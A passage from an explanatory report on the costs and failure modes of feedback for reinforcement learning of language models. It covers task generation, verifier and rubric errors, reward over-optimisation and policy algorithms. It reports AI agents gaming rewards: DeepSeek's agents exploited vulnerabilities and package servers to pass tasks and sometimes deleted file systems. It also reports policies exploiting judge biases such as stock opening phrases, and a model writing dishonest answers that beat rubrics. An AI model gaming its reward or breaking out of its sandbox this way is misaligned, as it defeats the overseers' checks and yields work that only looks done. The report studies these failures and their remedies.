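On health tasks, introducing criteria gradually mattered most. Motwani and colleagues suggest that pairwise comparison added little because health criteria are more concrete than those for stories. A judge can tell whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects more easily than it can score a story's plot.

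Thirteen general criteria did at least as well as a separate rubric for every conversation, which could make rubrics less expensive. However, the 13 came from HealthBench's existing rubrics, so the experiment still relied on paid expert work. The method also needs many comparisons. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so judging each pair once with all 13 criteria active takes 364 comparisons per prompt. Motwani and colleagues suggest Swiss-style tournaments to reduce the number.

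### How DeepSeek produces tasks

Much professional work involves using software as well as writing an answer, so the policy also needs a software environment to work in. Huxiu gives the example of a manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting with someone in Shanghai next week. To train a model on this task, a supplier has to build a mailbox, a calendar and a booking system that respond to whatever the model does, along with a way to grade the result. The grading has to check more than whether an email was sent, because the email may have gone to the wrong person or lacked an attachment.

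*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes how to produce such tasks largely automatically. It is the technical report on a 552-billion-parameter model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek launched in September 2026. Each task consists of a problem, an environment and a verification system. DeepSeek trains its model to build better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness. A task should be hard enough to be worth attempting and have no serious flaw in any of its parts or in how they fit together.

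For programming, the raw material is public GitHub repositories and difficult coding sessions from DeepSeek's employees and partners. Several agents then share the work:

1. One agent checks that the project runs in a container and that a program can verify the result. It picks a starting point in the project's history, designs several possible changes and lists what the tests should check.
2. A second agent installs the software, sets up the tests and the task description, tries everything out and removes any traces of the solution.
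3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspector studies the environment and the attempts. It looks for errors, tests that don't match the description, and ways to pass without doing the work.
5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it and adjusts any checks that are too easy or too hard. The task then goes through verification again.

The attempts in step 3 matter because some faults only appear when an agent tries to solve the task. If capable agents all fail the same test, for instance, the description may omit something the test requires. DeepSeek also rechecks tasks during later training runs, since every run produces new attempts to examine.

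For office work, DeepSeek builds imitations of business software with the same inputs, outputs and restrictions as the real products. Employees report cases in which the model failed, and the system reconstructs those situations so the model can train on them.

DeepSeek introduced no new training algorithms for this model. It used supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a final distillation stage, much as it had before, and it attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" in post-training to better data and environments. That seems consistent with an unnamed source's claim to Huxiu that about 90% of DeepSeek's researchers work on data. DeepSeek's explanation is convincing as an account of where it put its effort, but weaker as a measurement of what caused the gains, because the model was also new and its scores kept rising with more reinforcement learning. Better tasks and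 more training on them could both have contributed. A clean test would be to train the same model for equally long on the old tasks and the new ones.

### What still costs money

Automatic production replaces some wages with computing costs. Every attempt needs its own sandbox, an isolated machine or container where the model can't damage anything outside it. DeepSeek's training needed millions of them at once. DeepSeek improved how containers share memory and processors, which raised the number that one server could run from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. A million containers would then need about 400 servers instead of about 1,000. These servers are separate from the GPUs that train the model.

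The sandboxes also need good security. DeepSeek's agents often tried to get rewards without doing the task. Some exploited recently disclosed software vulnerabilities or found answers through servers that distribute software packages. Others accidentally deleted important files or the whole file system. DeepSeek restricts what each sandbox can access and counts a crash the agent caused as a failed attempt.

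Labs also buy tasks and environments from suppliers. The prices below come from interviews and trade reporting, not published contracts, and the dollar equivalents of the Chinese prices are approximate.

| What the laboratory buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
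| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Record of a user's actions in China | 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) | Huxiu |
| Full record of a piece of work in China | about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) | Huxiu |

The $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee. Two founders of environment companies independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell to other laboratories.

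A copied website can support hundreds of tasks. If a $20,000 copy is used for 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the price of each. Coding environments more often contain only one task, but they are cheap to set up. Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories keep the websites they buy and reuse them for later models.

Computation can cost as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the cost from the $15 that xAI charged for a million Grok 4 output tokens. At that price, an attempt of 100,000 tokens costs $1.50, so using a task five times with 64 attempts each time costs $480. Mechanize expected attempts to become five times longer within a year, which would raise this to $2,400. It concludes that saving a few hundred dollars on a poor task is a false economy. Mechanize sells tasks, and token prices probably exceed the cost of producing the tokens, but the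 argument holds whenever the computation costs much more than the task.

A task that costs $200 to $2,000 costs $0.63 to $6.25 per graded attempt when spread over the same 320 attempts, excluding the cost of running the tests. The lower end is about half the price of an ordinary human preference label, and the upper end is far below the $67 for a senior lawyer's comparison.

Tasks also become less useful as the policy improves. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the policy to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, because it learns nothing from a task it never solves, and such a task may be impossible. One said that a laboratory might drop a task once the policy solves it about 70% of the time. Laboratories therefore have to keep buying harder tasks or have their own staff and agents make them.

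The interviewees found experts fairly easy to recruit but harder to manage. Someone has to check that contractors aren't having chatbots write the tasks, and that the tasks are sound. One laboratory researcher complained of many useless environments for which a language model had written a faulty copy of a website. Huxiu reports that Chinese buyers now test whether purchased data improves a model, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor.

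### When the tests are wrong

Even carefully reviewed tests can reject correct work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from real repositories. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with unfair tests or unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems and found serious faults in 59.4%.

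Huxiu repeats the 59.4% figure as the result of a spot check, which makes the benchmark sound worse than OpenAI's evidence suggests. OpenAI picked the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and problems with faulty tests are more common in such a group. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. The true share may be higher, since OpenAI didn't review the rest.

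In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests accepted only solutions written in a particular way. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One problem's description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a code change that had repaired three faults.

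SWE-bench Verified is used to evaluate finished models, but laboratories produce training tasks from pull requests in much the same way. Developers wrote the tests in each pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can easily reject a correct solution that differs from the developer's own. During training, a solution rejected this way receives a reward of zero.

Tests can also be too weak. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken, some of them because an incomplete solution can pass. It also withdraws OpenAI's earlier recommendation of the benchmark as a replacement. Training environments may have similar gaps. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) states that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in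 their version-control logs, where a model may be able to find the solution. CMLKevin and Sun were proposing an auditing service and did not explain how they arrived at the figure.

In OpenAI's second audit, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. If each review took an hour at $50, checking a task would cost $250, more than the cheapest tasks cost to buy. A review by agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, compared with the engineers' 249. The two reviews differed most on tests that were too weak, which the engineers found in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents' review found in 4.1%.

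## How errors in cheap feedback affect the trained model

Every cheap form of feedback produces some wrong rewards, but some errors do more harm than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers and concluded that the error rate matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause the error. A labeller's random mistakes mostly slow training, whereas a judge that gives full marks to any answer with a certain opening phrase can ruin the model, even if hardly any answers start that way at first.

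### Random errors

Suppose people prefer response a to response b with probability p, and careless labelling then flips each label with probability e. The share of recorded labels that favour a is

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If 80% of people prefer a and 30% of labels flip, a wins 62% of the recorded comparisons. It still wins a majority, as it would at any error rate e below one half, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 30 percentage points to 12, or 0.4 times the original. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so measuring the smaller lead with the same relative precision takes about 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. In general, the multiplier is roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 1.6 at an error rate of 10% and 25 at 40%.

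Cheap labels can still be good value at these rates. Six AI labels with 30% random errors would hold about as much information as one error-free label. At a cent each, the six labels cost six cents, while one ordinary human label costs $1.30 and can also be wrong.

Random errors also shrink the differences between reward scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80% preference for one response corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. If errors reduce that preference to 62%, the difference falls to 0.49. With β at 0.5, the best policy would favour the better response 16 to 1 after training on clean labels but only 2.7 to 1 after training on noisy ones. A laboratory can lower β to compensate.

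Pass-or-fail rewards behave similarly. If a verifier accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones, a right answer receives on average 1 − f − m more reward than a wrong one. As long as this difference is positive, training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker on the MATH-500 benchmark rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, a difference of 0.90. A language model used as the checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, a difference of 0.50.

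In one experiment covered by the review, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions. It reached 75.9% with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the tolerance depends on the model. MATH-500 is also a doubtful test for Qwen models. A related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could complete more than half of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text, and completely random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct ones. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

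Slower learning can also produce a worse final model, because the amount of training is limited. In experiments with a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty, random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending mostly on the model.

### Errors that favour one kind of response

A judge's consistent bias toward long or confident answers doesn't average out. Suppose a short answer deserves a score 0.3 higher than a long one, but the judge adds 0.5 for length. People would choose the short answer 57% of the time, while the judge would choose the long one 55% of the time. Buying a million more labels would make the estimate of the judge's preference more precise, but wouldn't bring it closer to what people prefer.

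In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained small models to add and subtract decimals, where a program can check every answer, and deliberately added errors to the checking. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving at 64%, compared with 86% under correct checking. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%.

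The two words had such different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answers. The model put "Certainly!" in front of otherwise sound working. Once nearly every answer earned full reward, the model had nothing left to learn from, but it kept what it already knew. In the second case, it wrote something that looked like Python code and then made up the output, so training reinforced a habit that produced wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome depended mainly on how often the model already showed the rewarded habit and on whether answers with that habit tended to be right.

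The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the harm to the trained model. When the checker accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one, accuracy levelled off too early. Accepting only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, produced fewer errors at the start but a worse model, apparently because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. A checker that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly all the right answers, but this only delayed training. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to add repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

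### Over-optimisation

A reward model's errors are usually subtler than a magic word, but enough optimisation exposes them too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard account in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring the effect with people would have taken a huge number of labels, so they used a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised responses against each proxy. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

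The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. For this method, Gao and colleagues found that

true reward = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant a sets how fast the reward rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors catch up. Both depend on the size of the proxy and of its dataset. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), so with a = 1 and b = 0.25 the peak is at d = 2. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, shows how many responses this would take.

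| Responses sampled per prompt | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

In this example, sampling 22,000 responses takes 150 times as much computation as sampling 147 and gives a worse result. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves further from the starting policy for the same change in reward, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

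In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues showed that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

The 2022 study did not establish how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule for this:

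largest gain ≈ constant × √(smaller of log M and K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. While K is small, the gain grows with its square root, as Gao and colleagues had found. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation stops helping and may do harm. More comparisons raise the maximum gain, but very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 increases √(log M) by only 12%. The safe KL limit therefore depends on the number of comparisons, and a laboratory that buys more labels can let the policy move a little further.

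Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and had them choose among up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The rule fitted the best achievable gains closely, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about as well. It also roughly held when random noise changed a third of the labels. The experiments involved no human labels and no reinforcement learning, so the rule still needs testing in a real training run.

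### How good a cheap grader has to be

To choose a judge, a laboratory can measure how closely each candidate's verdicts agree with a trusted reference on a sample of responses. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well this agreement predicts the quality of the trained model. The study used more than 11,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial tasks with rubrics, using a different language model as the judge each time. Three leading models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) provided the reference verdicts and scored the trained models.

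The table shows agreement between the grader and the reference on difficult medical questions, measured by F1. Precision is the share of the criteria the grader marked as met that the reference also marked as met. Recall is the share of the criteria the reference marked as met that the grader also marked as met. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and 1 means complete agreement.

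| Grader used in training | F1 | Trained 8B model | Trained 1.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

Gemma 4 26B was the best value. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost about $0.45 with it and $133 with Claude Opus 4.6, mostly because its tokens are much cheaper. Grading all of the roughly 97,000 rollouts from a full run would cost about $44 with Gemma and $12,900 with Opus. Averaged over the three fields, Gemma cut the estimated grading cost by 98.8%, and policies trained with it scored within 0.010 (one point out of 100) of those trained with the best grader tested. An even cheaper selection rule saved 99.7% but lost six points on the full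 set of medical questions, more than half of the available improvement.

However, Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, whereas a laboratory would have to choose its grader beforehand. They also never trained a policy with the expensive reference judges, because grading would have cost too much. The comparison shows that a cheap grader can match the best of the affordable ones, but it doesn't show whether the expensive judges would have trained a better model.

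Very weak graders made the models they trained worse. The smallest model's average answer shrank from 808 tokens to about one when LFM2 24B graded it. When the 8-billion-parameter model graded itself, it ended at half its starting score, although its F1 was the same as Gemma 4 26B's. The accuracy a grader needs seems to vary between experiments. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made the policy worse, while Qwen3 Next 80B improved the 8-billion-parameter model here with an accuracy of 65%.

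Several of the authors work for Handshake AI, a data supplier. AI judges did all the final scoring. Two human reviewers checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts and found no errors, which is reassuring, but the sample is very small. Answer length is a bigger worry. On the legal and financial tasks, the average answer grew from around 2,000 tokens to nearly 4,900, and by the end the 5,000-token limit was cutting off between 35% and 96% of answers. If the graders and the reference judges all favour longer answers, the final scores overstate the improvement.

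### Rubrics that reward unsupported answers

Plesner and colleagues tested the graders but not the rubrics. In the same month, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested whether rubrics written by language models would reward a dishonest answer. They built 169 tasks that call for a conclusion the supplied documents can't support. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents Covid-19, but the documents report no prevention trials. A generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a zero probability. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying that no figure could be derived scored 36.

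Each test had four steps:

1. A language model wrote a rubric from the question and the documents.
2. Claude Opus 5 read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it was honest.
3. A smaller Claude model used the rubric to grade this answer and an honest one.
4. Claude Opus 5 checked the first answer against a hidden list of the claims that the documents did and didn't support.

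The rubric failed if the dishonest answer scored at least as high as the honest one.

| Model that wrote the rubrics | Failures on 150 tasks |
|---|---|
| Leading models | 8% to 15% |
| Mid-tier models | 17% to 18% |
| Small model (GPT-5.4-mini) | 26% |

On 45 hard tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the hidden list never failed on these tasks, so a good rubric was possible. Telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the failure rate from 36% to 22% for the best model and from 67% to 49% for the worst of the three tested this way.

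The exact percentages depend heavily on the model that does the final check. When Qin and colleagues had different models check the same rubrics, answers and scores from the hard tasks, Claude Opus 5 found failures on 33% of the tasks, Gemini-3.8-flash on 67% and GPT-5.6-sol on 76%.

### Why both results can hold

Plesner and colleagues graded answers that small policies wrote during runs of about 100 steps, whereas Qin and colleagues graded answers from a much stronger model that had read the rubric and was trying to exploit it. In a smaller test, Qin and colleagues instead had an ordinary model, which never saw the rubric, write five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. The top-scoring answer was honest on all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer. The other five tasks had none, so choosing by rubric score produced a dishonest answer 28% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice.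 Generated rubrics can therefore beat random choice among ordinary answers and still fail against deliberate attack. Reinforcement learning starts with ordinary answers, but the longer it runs, the more they resemble answers written to score well.

A better grader also can't repair a bad rubric. Anyone who applied the ivermectin rubric as written would give full marks to the unsupported 0.0%. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate grading errors from rubric flaws by having three leading models apply the same rubric as the training judge, so that any difference in scores must come from the judges. Gupta and Joshi report that, in a comparison with such a panel on medical tasks, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge. There was no such trend with a strong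 judge, but judges working without a rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts.

Average agreement with a reference is also a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose a grader gives the full reward of 1 to a worthless kind of answer that the policy writes once in 1,000 attempts, and correctly gives every other answer 0.4. The grader is right 99.9% of the time, and a test on 500 answers has a 61% chance of including no worthless ones. But the optimal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/β), so 29% of its answers would be worthless with β at 0.1, and 99% with β at 0.05. A grader that gets a random 20% of verdicts wrong would do much worse on the same test, but its errors wouldn't consistently favor any kind of answer, so the policy couldn't learn to exploit them.

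### Biases in judges

Some judges have faults of this kind. According to Gupta and Joshi, adding a single symbol or a generic opening such as "Thought Process:" made Llama-3-70B accept wrong answers 81% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 15%. When a policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94% of its outputs consisted of only the opening phrase. These judges are older, but larger ones weren't reliably safer. In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

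Style can account for much of a reward. In a test of models that score individual reasoning steps, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses. A confident tone also affects the reward. Qin and colleagues tried a generic rubric that rewarded decisive, well-cited answers and penalised hedging, and dishonest answers beat the rubric on 64% of the hard tasks.

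Self-preference is harder to measure. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing. Self-preference alone doesn't explain the collapse in Plesner and colleagues' experiment when Qwen3 8B graded itself, because the same grader also left the 4-billion and 1.7-billion-parameter models below their starting scores. A 235-billion-parameter model from the same family trained all three sizes successfully. Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause of the collapse.

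Asking a judge to explain its choice doesn't guarantee a sound judgement. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that compares two responses on several criteria before choosing one. When they rewarded only the final choice, the accuracy of that choice rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The judge had apparently learned to pick a winner and then write reasons to match. The team then added guidance on choosing criteria and a separate model that checked each verdict without seeing the final choice. These changes raised accuracy to 76.7% on the final choice and 65.8% on individual criteria.

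A policy doesn't exploit every bias in its judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for adding known biases to a judge and tracking when the policy starts to exploit them during training. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment of this type in which policies began exploiting six of eight added biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A run of 100 steps would be long enough to reveal the earliest of the six but not the latest.

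### Remedies and what they cost

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained separately on the same preferences. Their scores tend to agree on familiar responses and differ on strange ones. If three models give an odd one scores of 5, 2 and 1, using the lowest score removes most of the incentive to produce similar responses. Aouad and colleagues note that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that they don't eliminate it. Models that share a bias towards length will all overrate the same long response. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges also shared so many errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

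They also collect results for several remedies aimed at particular errors.

| Remedy | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the updates for known error rates | 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward | Failed when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes |
| Having a small model recheck answers that a rule rejects | 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more time per step | Nobody reported how often the small model accepts wrong answers |
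| Training the judge on phrases known to fool it | Prevented all eight collapses | Newly found phrases still worked 9% to 31% of the time |
| Repairing exploitable coding tasks automatically | Fixed 9 of 11 tasks for $3.60 | Covers only the faults that an audit finds |

Almost all of these tests covered only one kind of error. Another option is to limit what the judge can see. Yu and colleagues hide the image from a judge that grades responses about it, because a judge that can see the image may work out the right answer itself and credit a response for something the response doesn't contain. In their audits, this and the automatic checks described earlier reduced false acceptances that a policy could exploit.

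A laboratory can also use an accurate but expensive verifier for part of the run. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, using the correct verifier on every tenth step was enough to get past most of the early plateaus. Preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it on every second step, which would save at most half the cost of using it throughout. Even then, the policy usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct working.

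Using a stronger judge only to monitor training costs much less than having it grade every rollout. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scores the policy on separate test prompts every 20 steps, once with the training judge and once with a stronger judge from another model family. If one judge is always a little too generous, its scores are higher throughout, but this fixed bias can't make the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's keep rising. A growing gap is therefore a good reason to stop the run. At the price Plesner and colleagues recorded, having Claude Opus 4.6 grade 100 medical answers at each of five checks would cost about $67, compared with $12,900 for grading every rollout.

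The stronger judge can also have weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained against judges that reason before they grade, and that learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge used to check them. These policies won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark that relies on AI judges. A laboratory could catch this by paying people to compare a small sample of the highest-scoring answers with the starting model's answers, which would cost little at ordinary label prices.

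## What each policy optimisation algorithm computes and stores

A policy optimisation algorithm turns the reward, whatever its source, into changes to the policy's parameters. The choice of algorithm determines how many models the GPUs must hold in memory at once, whether the policy writes responses during training, and how many it writes for each prompt. Early RLHF used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and most of PPO's successors save money by leaving out one of its parts.

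### One PPO update

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, each token counts as an action, and an update goes like this:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses. The training code records the probability that the policy gave each token it chose.
2. The reward model scores each complete response. The code also subtracts the KL penalty, token by token.
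3. Another network, the value model, reads each response up to a given token and predicts the reward it will end with. From these predictions and the actual reward, the code estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better or worse the outcome looks because of that token.
4. The code divides the token's probability under the current policy by the recorded one. This ratio starts at 1 and moves as the policy changes.
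5. The code adjusts the policy to increase the average of the expression below over all tokens. It also adjusts the value model to predict the rewards better.
6. After several passes through the same batch, the policy writes a new one.

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio is the ratio kept within a fixed range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and has an advantage of 0.5. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases the expression from 0.5 to 0.6, but raising it further, even to 0.20, leaves the expression at 0.6. The minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the advantage is −0.5 and the probability has risen to 0.15, the unclipped product is −0.75 and the clipped product is −0.6. The minimum is the unclipped −0.75, so lowering the probability still increases the expression.

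Clipping makes it safer to train on the same batch several times, which reduces the need to generate new responses. On seven simulated robot tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the updates, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

The value model assigns credit within a response. Suppose the policy gets a maths problem wrong and receives a reward of 0. The value model predicted a reward of 0.7 until the policy made a sign error, and 0.2 afterwards. If the advantage is the change in the prediction, the error gets −0.5 and the correct steps before it get 0. This works well if the predictions are accurate, but if the value model misses the error, other steps get the negative advantage instead. The alternative, which *EVPO* (2026) writes out for pass-or-fail tasks, is to subtract the prediction from the final reward. The error and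 the correct steps before it then all get −0.7. This is noisier, but a poor value model can't consistently push training in the wrong direction. PPO usually blends the two methods, with a setting called λ controlling the mix.

### Four models in memory

Classical RLHF with PPO needs a policy, a value model, a reward model and a reference model. Training updates the policy and the value model, while the other two stay frozen. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) names the need for all four models as one of PPO's main practical problems.

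A model in training takes up eight times as much memory as a frozen one. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing the memory that training needs, counts 16 bytes per parameter for the usual set-up. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) itemises them as 2 bytes for the parameter, 2 for its gradient (which shows how to change it), 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for the running averages that the Adam optimiser uses to set the size of each step. A frozen model needs only the first 2. If all four models have 8 billion parameters, PPO needs

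(16 + 16 + 2 + 2) × 8 billion bytes = 288 GB

This count excludes activations (intermediate results that the update needs) and the extra copy of the policy in the generation engine. The models can also differ in size. By this count, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model would take 12 GB, while training its 175-billion-parameter policy would take 2,800 GB.

### Replacing the value model with more responses

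*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no value model. The paper gives two reasons for dropping it. A value model is usually about as large as the policy, and because the reward normally arrives only at the last token, it is hard to train one that predicts well at every earlier token. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group:

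GRPO advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues applied to RLHF at about the same time, compares each response with the others:

RLOO advantage = reward − average reward of the other responses

Suppose the policy answers a question four times and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the GRPO advantages are 1, −1, −1 and 1. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three responses, which is 1/3 for a right response and 2/3 for a wrong one, so its advantages are 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 and 0.67. Lambert explains that leaving a response out of its own baseline keeps the estimate unbiased. Leaving it out only multiplies the reward's distance from the group average by a constant, here 4/3. *OR Else* (2026) points out that GRPO's estimate depends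 on how the code computes the standard deviation. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared differences would give GRPO advantages of ±0.87.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify noise. Scores of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 from a judge would also produce 1, −1, −1 and 1, even though a difference of 0.01 may be noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out. The choice may not matter much when there is a final answer to check. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems with division by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or by neither.

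Without the value model, the 8-billion-parameter example needs 160 GB instead of 288 GB, but the policy has to generate several responses to each prompt. PPO can learn from one response per prompt, so a batch of 1,024 responses can cover 1,024 prompts, while GRPO with 16 responses per prompt covers only 64. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, probably more than necessary. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found no benefit from more than eight.

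Credit also becomes less precise, because every token in a response gets the same advantage. In the maths example, the sound steps before the wrong sign get the same negative advantage as the sign. Sound steps also appear in right answers, so these errors in credit average out, but only after the policy has generated many responses.

### When a value model is worth its cost

The early evidence was against value models. Ahmadian and colleagues trained models of about 7 billion parameters on human preference data and had GPT-4 compare their outputs with reference responses. On summaries, RLOO with four responses per prompt won 77.9% of comparisons, PPO 67.6% and DPO 66.6%. On dialogue with a Llama model, RLOO won 64.1%, PPO 32.0% and DPO 61.9%. The PPO-trained Llama model wrote only 16 tokens on average, compared with 61 for RLOO. That PPO run had probably gone wrong, so the 32-point gap is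 weak evidence about value models in general. More convincingly, PPO's reward rose steadily as they changed λ to rely less on the value model's intermediate predictions. They also found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss and that removing it did no harm. They argue that a pretrained policy's updates are less noisy than those of a robot learning from scratch because the policy already puts most of its probability on a few tokens.

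Ordinary value models also seem to be bad at tracking how the expected reward changes within a response, which GRPO can't do. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that they fail at this, though they can tell responses apart. *EVPO* finds that a value model can help or hurt, depending on whether its predictions explain any of the variation in rewards. Researchers are trying to build better value models. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), training with a value model needed fewer samples than training without one, and in the long run a value model that generates text did better than the usual kind, which outputs only a number.

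The largest direct comparison is from November 2026. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, carried out more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and found that the answer depends on the batch size, meaning the number of responses behind each update. They measure how closely an update points in the direction that would really raise the expected reward, on a scale where 1 is the same direction and 0 is unrelated. For a batch of B responses, this is approximately

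c / √(1 + ν/B)

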